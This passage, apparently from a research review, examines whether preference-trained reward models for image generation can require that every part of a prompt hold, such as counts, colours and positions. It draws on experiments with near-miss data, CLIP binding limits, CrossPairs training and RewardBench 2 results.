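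People also disagreed more about longer prompts. Among the skill prompts, those with the highest agreement averaged 21 characters and those with the lowest averaged 82. People agreed about "five cats" and "a green boat", but disagreed about a prompt that put soup behind a cheese platter, to the left of some wine glasses and below some crackers. Long prompts also included unfamiliar names or vague descriptions more often, so the number of parts is only one possible explanation. Still, a compositional specification needs reliable labels for prompts with several objects and relations.

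The overall ratings also obscured a weakness in counting. When raters judged images word by word or by answering questions, the generators did worst on counting and complex language. In the overall ratings, many other skills looked just as difficult. This is the Gecko result most relevant to the dispute, because it suggests that information about counts is lost when raters give a picture a single score. The raters could evidently see miscounts, since they reported them when asked about each part.

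### How often the method changed the winner

On the skill prompts, the four methods largely agreed about which generators were better. On the prompts from existing datasets, they disagreed about the winner in three of the six pairings, all of which involved Imagen. Against Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, Imagen lost by 0.74 to 0.86 when raters judged the match word by word, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but won by 0.84 to 0.76 when they answered questions. The overall ratings agreed with the word-by-word method, and the side-by-side choices agreed with the questions, so the disagreement was not simply between judging parts and judging wholes.

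"Unsure" ratings may account for some of these reversals. In the word-by-word method, 44% of the ratings for Imagen's pictures were "unsure", compared with 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If many of the words rated "unsure" matched the pictures, Imagen's score was too low.

After Wiles and colleagues removed the prompts that raters found hardest to judge, the word-by-word method and the question-based method always agreed on how two generators compared. On these prompts, though, scores from the three methods that rate one picture at a time predicted the side-by-side result for individual pairs only about 71% of the time. The three methods did almost equally well, so splitting the judgment into parts predicted the side-by-side choice no better than an overall rating did. A developer who ranks generators can average out such differences over many prompts, but a reward model learns from the individual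 pairs, so the noise affects it more.

Lists of questions can also misjudge a picture. For "A wood carving of an owl", the questions asked whether there was an owl, whether there was a wood carving and whether the carving was made of wood. A picture of a live owl beside a carved wooden duck would pass all three, because no question asked whether the carving was of an owl. For "A church without a steeple", one question asked whether the church had a steeple, so a correct picture could lose a point. Such errors can remain even when agreement on the answers is high.

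### An experiment with planted errors

Gecko has no independent record of the errors in each picture, so it can't show how often raters missed one. A direct test would use pictures to which researchers had deliberately added errors.

Researchers could start with two different pictures, X and Y, that both satisfy the cup prompt. Half the raters would compare X with a copy of Y with one cup removed, and the other half would compare Y with a copy of X with one cup removed. If X has better light, it has that advantage in both halves, so any difference between the halves in how often raters choose X must come from the missing cup. Using two different pictures also keeps raters from ignoring the prompt and just looking for the edit.

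One group of raters would say which picture they prefer, as in most preference datasets. A second would say which picture matches the prompt better. A third would answer the second group's question after checking each picture against a list of the six atoms. With 1,000 choices per group, a difference of five percentage points between groups would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Immediately after each choice, the pictures would be hidden and the rater would also say how many cups each one had. Some wrong answers would come from people who had noticed the error and forgotten it. But raters who prefer the two-cup picture and correctly recall that it had two cups must have noticed the error and not minded. A list of parts would hardly change what they like, and a generator that learns from their preferences will learn that the count doesn't have to be right. If most raters believe that both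 pictures had three cups, and the group with the list reliably chooses the correct picture, then ordinary preference data lacks information about the count because people didn't check it.

The researchers should repeat the test with other near misses, such as a white plate, cups on the wrong side, or eight cups where the prompt asks for nine. They should also use prompts with three, six and ten atoms. If people miss errors because checking takes effort, the list should help little with three atoms and much more with ten.

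## Whether one score fitted to comparisons can encode that every part must hold

When a picture leaves out a cup that the prompt asked for, a reward model can treat the omission as one fault among several, which good lighting can make up for, or as a failure of the whole request. The Bradley-Terry model allows both, and which one a reward model learns depends largely on which pictures raters compared.

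### Adding up parts or requiring all of them

Take a shorter prompt, "three red cups", with three atoms: the object, the colour and the number. Let s stand for how good a picture looks. An additive score is

r = s + w × (number of atoms satisfied)

and a conjunctive score is

r = s + B if all three atoms hold, and r = s otherwise

With w = 1 and B = 3, both scores give a fully correct picture 3 points for accuracy. They differ on a nearly correct picture that looks better.

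| Picture | Looks (s) | Atoms right | Additive score | Conjunctive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three red cups, flat light | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two red cups, warm light | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The correct picture wins with probability σ(3.0 − 3.5) = 0.38 under the additive score and σ(3.0 − 1.5) = 0.82 under the conjunctive score.

Psychologists who study judgment call the additive rule compensatory, because a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. In 1970 Hillel Einhorn described alternatives, including a conjunctive model, and found that they fitted certain decision data better than a linear model did. The conjunctive model works like a set of cut-offs, and an option has to pass every one. According to Ogilvie's *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (1978), this model suits decisions where wrongly accepting something has serious consequences,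 although linear models approximate most judgments well. People who click on pictures for fun lose nothing by accepting two cups, so they may well judge in a compensatory way.

It can be hard to tell from people's choices which rule they follow. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunctive Models Heterogeneous Consumers* reports that conjunctive-type models of shopping predicted as well as linear ones but could predict different choices. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* warns that a logistic regression can fit noisy responses well and still misrepresent the decision process. The same warning applies to reward models that use the Bradley-Terry model, which is a form of logistic regression.

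An additive score can still rank correct pictures first. With w = 2, the correct picture above scores 6.0 and the near miss 5.5. If the weight of every atom exceeds the largest possible difference in looks, every fully correct picture outranks every incorrect one. The two kinds of score then disagree only about incorrect pictures, where the additive score is better for training. If a generator draws four pictures and all are wrong, training on a purely conjunctive score reinforces the best-looking one, whatever it contains, while an additive score also gives credit for each atom a picture satisfies.

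But training fits these weights to raters' choices, so they reflect how strongly raters react to an error. If raters choose correct pictures over equally attractive near misses 60% of the time, the fitted score gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and a modest advantage in looks outweighs it. Large gaps require nearly unanimous raters. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, notes that if one output always wins, an unrestrained fit can push the gap toward infinity.

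### What comparisons determine

Comparisons depend only on differences in score, so they determine a score only up to an added constant, which may differ for each prompt. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that the same holds for rankings of any number of outputs, so asking raters to rank ten pictures instead of two doesn't determine the constant either.

A reward model can still learn a conjunction. Additive and conjunctive scores differ in the gaps between pictures, and comparisons can determine those gaps if they link the pictures. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* gives the condition that a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other. If raters compared only poems with poems and code with code, the scores of a poem and a program would have no common scale. Similarly, if no chain of comparisons links near misses to correct pictures, the gap between them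 depends on how the network generalises.

The constant does hide whether any picture satisfies the prompt. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, recover this information by letting raters reject every option. Rejection has a score of zero, and the chance of choosing output i is

P(i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + the sum of e^(Rⱼ) over all outputs j)

If two pictures score 1 and 0, raters choose the first 58% of the time, choose the second 21% of the time, and reject both 21% of the time. If they score −2 and −3, the figures are 11%, 4% and 84%. In both cases, 73% of the raters who choose a picture choose the first, so ordinary comparisons would give the same result.

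Rho and Lee count an output as acceptable if its score is above zero. In their experiments with text, choosing the best of 32 outputs by the usual method gave more than twice as many unacceptable results as taking a single output, and a calibrated threshold cut such failures by 70%. For the cup prompt, though, an acceptable picture is sure to satisfy every part only if raters reject all pictures that don't. If raters accept a picture of two attractive cups, it will score above zero.

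### Why the data must contain near misses

Suppose raters follow the conjunctive score for "three red cups", with B = 3. Each training pair contains a correct picture and an incorrect one that looks equally good. In half of the pairs, the incorrect picture has one atom right, such as two blue cups, and in the other half it has none right, such as a green bottle. No incorrect picture is a near miss. The table gives the chance that the correct picture wins under three rules that could explain the choices.

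| Rule | Against one atom right | Against none right | Average training loss | Against an equally attractive near miss | Against a near miss with 1.5 more for looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three atoms required | 95% | 95% | 0.191 | 95% | 82% |
| Additive, with the best-fitting w of 1.22 | 92% | 97% | 0.199 | 77% | 43% |
| Any two atoms are enough | 95% | 95% | 0.191 | 50% | 18% |

The additive rule fits almost as well as the true one, although a few hundred comparisons would usually reveal the difference. No number of these comparisons can rule out the "any two" rule, which gives a near miss full marks but predicts the same choices as the true rule for every training pair.

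The same argument works for any number of atoms. A rule that requires all of them and a rule that ignores just the colour of the plate differ only on pictures where that colour is the sole error. So only these near misses can show that the colour is required. A request with k atoms needs k kinds of near miss, three for the short prompt and six for the full cup prompt.

In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992), Goldman and Kearns study how few examples a teacher needs to identify a rule. They construct a family of rules in which each example eliminates only one rival, so the teacher must show an example for every rival.

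A prompt with k atoms has k types of near miss, each with one atom wrong, but 2^k combinations of right and wrong atoms. Six atoms give 64 combinations and ten give 1,024. If a reward model already requires every atom in some set to hold, the k near misses show which atoms are in the set. Without that requirement, they show that each atom matters when the others are right, but not how raters rank pictures with several errors. A neural network may also generalise, for example by applying what it learned from pictures with the wrong number of dogs to pictures of cups.

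Common ways of collecting preference data can leave out near misses. Developers often draw N outputs and pair the best with a rejected one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee and Balcan (2026) show that a larger N widens the gap in quality within pairs but weakens the links between outputs. If a generator draws many pictures of cups, pairing the best with the worst will seldom compare a picture of three cups with a picture of two.

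Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which trains reward models for simulated robots, tested standard methods with 200 to 2,000 comparisons. The methods improved slightly and soon levelled off, because the extra comparisons reinforced the same misleading features.

Developers can instead create near misses deliberately. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) makes small edits to high-scoring records of an agent's work, each meant to introduce one fault, to test reward models for AI agents. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train on similar pairs, made by having a language model rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one quality, such as factual accuracy. Rewriting often also changes other things, such as length, so they also pair answers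 with an unrelated question and label the answers as tied. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that pairs differing in one relevant attribute can recover a reward with an error that hardly depends on the number of irrelevant attributes. Their theorem covers rewards made up of single attributes and interactions between two attributes. That includes "red and cups" but not "red and cups and three". If C is +1 when an atom holds and −1 when it doesn't, the conjunction of three atoms is

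(1 + C₁)(1 + C₂)(1 + C₃) / 8

which multiplies out to include the three-way term C₁C₂C₃. The researchers expect the proof to extend to such terms with more algebra. However, their guarantee of exact recovery requires a reward with few terms, and the number of terms in a conjunction doubles with each atom.

### What inattention costs

A reward model learns from near misses only if raters react to them. If raters notice the error with probability q and otherwise choose at random, they pick the correct picture with probability 0.5 + q/2.

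With n comparisons, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 0.5/√n. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, q/2 must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives n ≈ 7.84/q².

| Chance of noticing (q) | Correct picture wins | Comparisons needed | Fitted gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 3,136 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 784 | 0.20 |
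| 0.2 | 60% | 196 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 31 | 1.10 |

The calculation assumes that choices are independent, that q is the same for every rater and pair, and that neither picture looks better on average. It also assumes that the analyst knows which picture contains which error. A reward model has to learn this, so it will probably need more data. If nothing learned about one atom carries over to another, six kinds of near miss at q = 0.1 require 4,704 comparisons. That is a small part of a dataset with a million pairs, if the dataset contains the right near misses.

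The last column casts more doubt on the view that enough comparisons will solve the problem. More comparisons give a more precise estimate of the gap but don't widen it. At q = 0.1, the near miss gets the higher score if raters would choose it for its looks in more than 55% of comparisons between equally accurate pictures. A reward model can therefore predict raters' choices very well and still give an attractive near miss a higher score than a correct picture.

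Inattentive raters may also do worse than choosing at random. If the near miss looks better, they might choose it 70% of the time. The correct picture then wins with probability q + 0.3(1 − q), which is 37% at q = 0.1 and exceeds 50% only when q is above about 0.29.

Making raters more attentive helps in both respects, since doubling q cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter and at least doubles the gap. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tries this with robot tasks. The robot works out which features its earlier data left unclear, then introduces each comparison with an explanation that directs the person's attention to them. Together with a better starting estimate, this recovered the true reward faster than a standard method of choosing questions. The person still chooses between whole outputs, but the explanation reminds them what to check, as a checklist would.

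### When the score compares two vectors

Some reward models may also be unable to compute the right score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model can approximate the true reward if that reward is a function of the vector representing the prompt and output. If a correct picture and an incorrect one have the same vector, any score computed from that vector will be the same for both.

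*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes an old form of this problem, called the superposition catastrophe. A network that represents a scene by adding up its features can't distinguish a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that CLIP has this problem because of its geometry. CLIP compares a picture with a text by taking the inner product of two vectors of length 1, one for each. By the paper's definition, an ideal CLIP would recognise objects, bind attributes to them, represent their positions, and handle negation. Kang and colleagues argue that any space of such vectors that meets the first requirement must fail each of the other three.

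For binding, the argument starts from a picture of a cup and a plate. Its vector should be close to "cup" and "plate" and far from every other object, and the best position is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1. Colour should shift an object's vector only a little, since a red cup and a blue cup are more alike than a cup and a plate. If red is equally typical of cups and plates, and blue is too, each colour adds the same small vector to either object. Before rescaling, the two scenes are then

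(cup + a little red) + (plate + a little blue)

(cup + a little blue) + (plate + a little red)

These sums are equal, so both pictures get the same score for every prompt. Apart from the rescaling, an inner product with such a sum is a sum with one term per part. This geometry therefore also favours a score that adds up the parts over one that requires every part to hold.

The proof doesn't completely rule out binding, though. Recognising objects requires only that the picture's vector be closer to "cup" than to the name of an absent object, such as "horse", but Kang and colleagues put the vector at the best possible position. A vector slightly away from that position could still identify the objects, and the difference could record which one is red. They show that random shifts don't make binding possible, but a network could learn a shift that isn't random.

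Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, give evidence that CLIP does record binding. They trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a given object from a single CLIP vector. For computer-drawn scenes with two objects and eight possible colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time with image vectors and 100% with text vectors. Accuracy was still 66% and 85% with vectors from networks deliberately trained to ignore binding, so the CLIP scores overstate how much binding it records, but a clear difference remains.

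CLIP fails when it compares the image and text vectors. Given a picture, its correct caption and a caption with the colours swapped, it chose the correct caption 58% of the time. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a matrix to transform the text vectors, leaving CLIP unchanged, and accuracy rose to 95%. The new score is still an inner product of one image vector and one text vector, so a score of this form can represent binding, at least in simple scenes.

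On a test with real photographs and swapped words, the improvement was smaller, from 62% to 74%. Recognition of single objects became slightly worse, which fits Kang and colleagues' idea that recognising objects conflicts with binding.

Kang and colleagues instead changed the form of the score. They compared every word with every patch of the image and trained a small network to compute the score from the resulting grid. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on a test of spatial relations, but only from 20.2% to 39.9% on a binding test. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

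Crowded scenes are harder to represent in a single vector. The accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' image classifiers fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested DINOv2, a vision network, on pictures with 18 coloured shapes and measured how much information its vectors contained about which combinations of colour and shape were present.

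| What the researchers read | Share of the information recovered |
|---|---|
| Summary vector, with a linear classifier | 14.3% |
| Summary vector, with a deep network | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors | 92.2% |

For a given prompt, a CLIP-style score is a linear function of the image vector, so the first row is the closest comparison. Once Huang and colleagues subtracted what could be predicted from the colours and shapes alone, the linear figure fell to 0.8%. However, they tested DINOv2 rather than CLIP, and a scene with 18 shapes is far more crowded than one with a few cups and a plate.

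These results apply most directly to PickScore, a reward model that scores a picture by comparing CLIP vectors. Preference training adjusts those vectors, so PickScore could in principle learn the alignment that Koishigarina and colleagues added with a matrix, if enough of its training pairs had swapped colours. The results don't carry over to HPSv3, whose vision-language backbone processes the patches together with the prompt, or to text reward models that process the request and the answer together. But Huang and colleagues note that their method measures what a classifier can extract, which the network may not use, so processing every patch doesn't guarantee correct binding.

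### An experiment to separate data from form

Researchers could use simulated raters to test whether the data or the form of the score is responsible. They would draw simple scenes by computer, so that they know which atoms hold, and generate the raters' choices from the conjunctive score with B = 3. They would train two kinds of reward model, one that compares two vectors and one with a vision-language backbone. They would train each kind once with near misses and once without, on the same number of pairs.

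The test would use new prompts and equally attractive pictures. It would measure how much the score drops from a correct picture to a near miss, and from a near miss to a picture with two errors. A reward model that has learned that every part must hold should give drops of about 3 and 0, whereas an additive score with equal weights gives two equal drops.

If both kinds of reward model learn that every part must hold, but only from data with near misses, the problem is the data's coverage, and better comparisons could solve it without a checklist. If only the vision-language version learns this, the form of the score also matters. If neither learns it even from many thousands of near misses, the case for splitting the request into parts becomes much stronger.

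The researchers could then replace the simulated choices with people's choices on the same pairs. If the reward models that had learned the conjunction now showed a much smaller gap between their scores for correct pictures and near misses, people probably overlooked the errors or didn't mind them. A better reward model wouldn't help then, because it would predict the same choices more accurately.

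## Whether trained reward models can tell a correct output from a near miss

In principle, a reward model trained on comparisons can learn that an output must satisfy every part of a request. Su and colleagues tested how well widely used reward models check those parts by keeping the picture fixed and changing the prompt. For example, a reward model might score a photograph of three cups against "three cups" and then against "two cups", and it passes if the correct description gets the higher score. Lighting and sharpness can't decide the result because both scores are for the same photograph.

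### One picture, two prompts

Su and colleagues made their pairs from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground has captions that mention the same things in different arrangements, such as a cup on a plate and a plate on a cup. WhatsUp tests position, CV-Bench tests spatial relations and counting, and CountBench tests counting up to ten. Random guessing would score 50% on each.

| Model | Winoground | CV-Bench, relations | WhatsUp, position | CV-Bench, counting | CountBench |
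|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 54.6% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 79.9% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 79.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% | 89.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 85.9% |

PickScore and HPSv2 did little better than guessing except on CountBench. HPSv3 did much better, but still trailed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model without preference training, on everything except CountBench. When captions swapped attributes between objects, HPSv3 picked the correct one 72.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

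Su and colleagues say that HPSv3 was made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and conclude that preference training lowered the model's Winoground score by about 17 points. But Ma and colleagues, who made HPSv3, say they started from an earlier model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The last row therefore doesn't show the score before preference training, and some of the gap may be due to the newer model.

### What preference training does to the backbone

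In a cleaner test, Su and colleagues also evaluated a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, before and after training it on about 120,000 comparisons from ImageRewardDB. Its accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average score on the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. It lost 18 points on position and 9 each on Winoground and swapped attributes. Counting hardly changed, so the losses were mainly in relations and binding.

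Su and colleagues call this forgetting, meaning that preference training overwrites abilities the backbone already had. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, which is that the score was computed differently after training. Before training, they used the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether this was a good image of the prompt, and afterward they used a new output layer that had started with random weights. The earliest saved versions of the trained model did worse on the visual tests than later ones, as we would expect if the new layer was still learning to use what the network already represented.

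Another of their experiments supports this. When they trained the "Yes" probability on the comparisons, visual understanding started near the original level and declined only mildly. But this version was about 2 points worse at predicting preferences. This may be partly because the formula puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley-Terry model. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predicted probability of a preference can't exceed σ(1), or about 73%. Multiplying the difference by a constant greater than 1 would raise this limit.

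Restricting which weights were trained didn't help much. Su and colleagues tried changing only four layers instead of nine, and also low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Both methods retained slightly more visual understanding but predicted preferences less well. The researchers also averaged the model's weights from before and after training, in various proportions. Preference accuracy was highest without averaging, and the averaged models' scores on the visual tests fell below a straight line between the scores of the two original models.

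### Pairs that share a picture

Su and colleagues blame the data. Their argument splits the score r(x, c) of picture x for prompt c into two terms. One is a(x), the picture's average score over all prompts, which captures how good it looks whatever the user asked for. The other, m(x, c), is the remainder, which captures how well the picture matches this prompt. For an ordinary pair, with two pictures and one prompt, the Bradley-Terry model uses the difference

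r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c) = [a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)]

Training rewards any increase in this sum when people preferred x₁. If x₁ has three cups and better light, the reward model can fit the choice by raising a(x₁) and learn nothing about cups. Now take one picture and two prompts:

r(x, c₁) − r(x, c₂) = m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂)

The picture's appearance cancels out, so the reward model can learn only from how well the picture matches the specification. The algebra shows that ordinary pairs allow a reward model to rely on appearance, but not that a model trained on them will.

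Su and colleagues call pairs with a shared picture CrossPairs. They made 37,444 of them from existing datasets, without collecting new labels. Many of the wrong captions are near misses in wording. Some swap the colours of two objects or reverse a relation such as "left of", and others give a count that is off by one. The researchers mixed the CrossPairs with the ImageRewardDB comparisons, which made up 76% of the total, and trained Qwen3-2B again.

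| Test | Before training | Preferences only | Preferences and CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Average of the visual tests | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Swapped attributes | 93.4% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| WhatsUp, position | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| CV-Bench, counting | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

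The extra pairs did not reduce preference accuracy, and they made the model better at counting than it had been at the start. However, accuracy on CV-Bench relations fell further. The pattern was similar with another backbone, SmolVLM2, whose visual average fell from 76.1% to 69.4% with preferences only and to 73.6% with the mixture.

Much of the benefit comes from the added visual data rather than the pairing. When Su and colleagues turned the same sources into ordinary question-answering exercises and used them alongside the preference data, the visual average reached 82.2%, a little over half the way from 78.4% to 85.3%. Preference accuracy was 65.2%, about a point lower than with CrossPairs.

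They then used the new reward model with image generators and report average gains on GenEval of 4.0% from best-of-n selection and 5.5% from reinforcement learning. The 4.0% corresponds to the model's average lead over seven other reward models when each picks one image from 50. Its lead over the best of the seven was 2.1 points with the generator SD-Turbo (64.5% against 62.4%) and 2.4 points with FLUX.1-Schnell (78.1% against 75.7%).

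In reinforcement learning on Pick-a-Pic prompts, SD3.5-M reached 61.5%, below the 63% it scores untrained in other projects. Su and colleagues deliberately used settings that produce poor pictures, with only ten generation steps and no guidance (a technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt). The experiment compares the rewards fairly, but it doesn't show that the best one improves a generator beyond its usual ability.

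### The prompt's own term

One objection to the same-picture test is that a term b(c) that depends only on the prompt doesn't cancel, and ordinary comparisons don't constrain that term. The following invented scores come from a reward model that adds 0.5 for a match, subtracts 0.5 for a mismatch, and arbitrarily adds 2 whenever the prompt asks for two cups.

| | Prompt: "three red cups" | Prompt: "two red cups" |
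|---|---|---|
| Picture of three cups | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Picture of two cups | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Within each column the correct picture has the higher score, so this reward model would always choose correctly between the two pictures for any one prompt. But in the top row the wrong prompt has the higher score, so the model gets 50% on the same-picture test, the same as guessing. Training on CrossPairs would raise its test score simply by correcting the extra 2 points.

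*Read It Back* (2026) and an earlier paper on masked image generators both rely on this distinction. In *Read It Back*, the reward is the probability that a pretrained vision-language model assigns to the prompt when given the picture. The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt is the same for every picture made from that prompt, so it cancels when those pictures are compared. In a small test of pictures for the same prompt, one with the requested two cats scored higher than one with five.

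*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) reports that training on CLIP's scores improved a generator's counting and binding, although CLIP is weak at both. The paper attributes this to CLIP only having to rank the pictures in a group correctly. Its supporting check doesn't quite test that explanation, because it kept ten correct pictures and halved or doubled the number in the prompt, which compares prompts instead of pictures. An error by a factor of two is also usually not a near miss.

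Su and colleagues answer the objection directly with one test, the alignment part of MJ-Bench. Each item has two pictures generated from the same prompt and a human label for which one follows the prompt better. Any term in the score that depends only on the prompt is the same for both pictures, so it cancels when they are compared.

| MJ-Bench category | Preferences only | Preferences and CrossPairs |
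|---|---|---|
| Objects | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Attributes | 62.0% | 66.4% |
| Counting | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| Spatial relations | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| Actions | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Overall | 62.4% | 68.0% |

So CrossPairs also improve rankings within a prompt. The model trained only on preferences ranks well over half of these pairs correctly but still gets more than a third wrong. The pictures also differ in style, so we can't tell from the table whether the model missed the errors or preferred the style of the incorrect picture.

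The results with generators are mixed on this point. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both compare pictures for one prompt, so neither depends on b(c). In selection, leaving out the CrossPairs made only a small, inconsistent difference. That supports the objection, since the same omission lowered scores on the same-picture tests by 7 points. In reinforcement learning the difference was large. With the preference-only reward, SD3.5-M's GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 rounds of training to about 39% after 50, while with CrossPairs it rose to 61.5%. A likely reason is that selection only chooses among pictures the generator already makes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the generator to make more of the pictures that the reward model scores too highly.

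Plain CLIP did surprisingly well at selecting from 50 FLUX.1-Schnell pictures per prompt. It reached 75.7%, ahead of PickScore (71.6%) and HPSv2 (71.8%), which are both CLIP models with preference training, but it came last with SD-Turbo. GenEval uses CLIP to check colours, which may give CLIP an unfair advantage, so this is weak evidence that preference training harmed the ranking.

Scoring prompts against a blank picture would help to measure b(c), the prompt's own term. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) asked six models 500 three-way questions about parts and wholes, with each picture replaced by a plain gray one. The models still got 66–95% right, evidently because wrong options such as "the pants are wearing the man" are implausible in any picture. In the same-picture test, researchers could score both prompts against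 a gray image and subtract those scores from the scores for the real picture. That should remove much of b(c), along with any advantage a model gets from recognising an unlikely caption.

Chodavarapu also found that training on near-miss questions has narrow effects. It raised accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions by 3 to 23 points, depending on the model, but most of the gain required spatial questions in the training data. Su and colleagues' result for actions on MJ-Bench is more encouraging because none of their wrong captions changed an action.

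### Why machine judges mix up features

Even without preference training, vision-language models make binding errors. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on search tasks adapted from psychology. The models always detected a green circle among red ones, even with 50 objects. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The errors appeared only when the target shared its features with other objects, so crowding alone didn't cause them.

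Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The models made more errors when a scene had more triplets in which one pair of objects shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a red cup, a blue cup and a blue plate form such a triplet, and a model might wrongly report a red plate. The cup prompt, with three red cups and a blue plate, contains no such triplet, so it is fairly easy by this measure.

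Counting was accurate up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike. A prompt for nine red cups is therefore difficult both because there are many objects and because they look alike. Campbell and colleagues explain both results by shared representations. A network that uses the same code for red in cups and plates can handle combinations it has never seen, but it can also attach the red to the wrong object, as people sometimes do at a glance.

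These were the leading models of 2024, but the backbones of reward models are usually much smaller. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied one such backbone, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-7B, from the model family behind HPSv3. They found that it describes an object in two steps. Attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a network) in layers 18–21 first locate the object. Heads in layers 21–27 then use that location to retrieve its colour and shape.

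To check this, Assouel and colleagues swapped the internal location codes of two objects. This was 93–99% effective at making the model name the other object's colour. They traced the model's ordinary binding errors to failures in the same mechanism, and could restore performance by correcting the mechanism's outputs.

Preference training might hurt binding more than counting because of which layers it changes. Su and colleagues changed only the last nine layers of Qwen3-2B, about a third of its language model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the last third is where the model retrieves colours and shapes. If Qwen3-2B is organised in the same way, preference training alters the layers that bind features to objects. Neither project tested this explanation.

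Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied errors in visual search in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B searched for a coloured letter, its attention went mostly to other letters with the same colour or shape. The researchers then trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to list every object with its coordinates, colour and shape before answering.

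The direct version and the version that listed the objects were both nearly perfect on scenes like those in training, which had one target. Only the listing version still did well with several targets, although extra targets should make the search easier. For counting, the researchers trained the models on scenes with up to 10 objects and tested them on scenes with 11 to 15. The direct version dropped to 0%, while the listing version still did well. Both had more trouble on real photographs, though listing still helped with larger counts.

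Most reward models, like the direct version, read the prompt and the picture and produce a score in a single pass, so they can't check the cups one by one. This favours judges that write out their checks, but writing at length isn't enough by itself. UnifiedReward-Think, a reward model that reasons in words before it answers, averaged only 69.6% on Su and colleagues' visual tests. That score may understate its ability, because its developers trained it to compare two pictures and the tests required it to rate one at a time.

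Huang and colleagues measured how much binding information vision networks retain and found that picture size matters too. In scenes of coloured shapes, a probe could recover 47.7% of this information from CLIP when the input was 224 pixels on a side, and 56.4% when it was 336. HPSv3 trains on pictures reduced to 448 by 448 pixels, in which the ninth cup in a crowded cupboard may be very small.

### Near misses in text

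Text reward models also have trouble with exact requirements, even though they don't have to find objects in a picture. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) added a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", to each of 160 requests from real users. For each request they collected one answer that satisfies the constraint and three that don't, using programs to check. They also checked by hand that obeying the constraint hadn't made the correct answer worse. The reward model has to pick the correct answer out of the four, so guessing gives 25%. All four answers respond to the same request, so any part of the score that depends only on the request can't affect the result.

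| Judge | Precise instructions | Staying on topic | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 66.3% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 80.5% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4% | 92.1% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9% | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2, 27B) | 40.3% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

The scores date from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced most of these judges. Each score for precise instructions is based on 160 requests and has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the top two are not clearly different. Still, all six judges scored far lower on precise instructions than on safety or staying on topic.

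The scores look lower than those for pictures partly because there are four options. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the correct answer has the same lead over each of the three others, 66.3% corresponds to about 86% in a choice between two, and 41.9% to about 68%.

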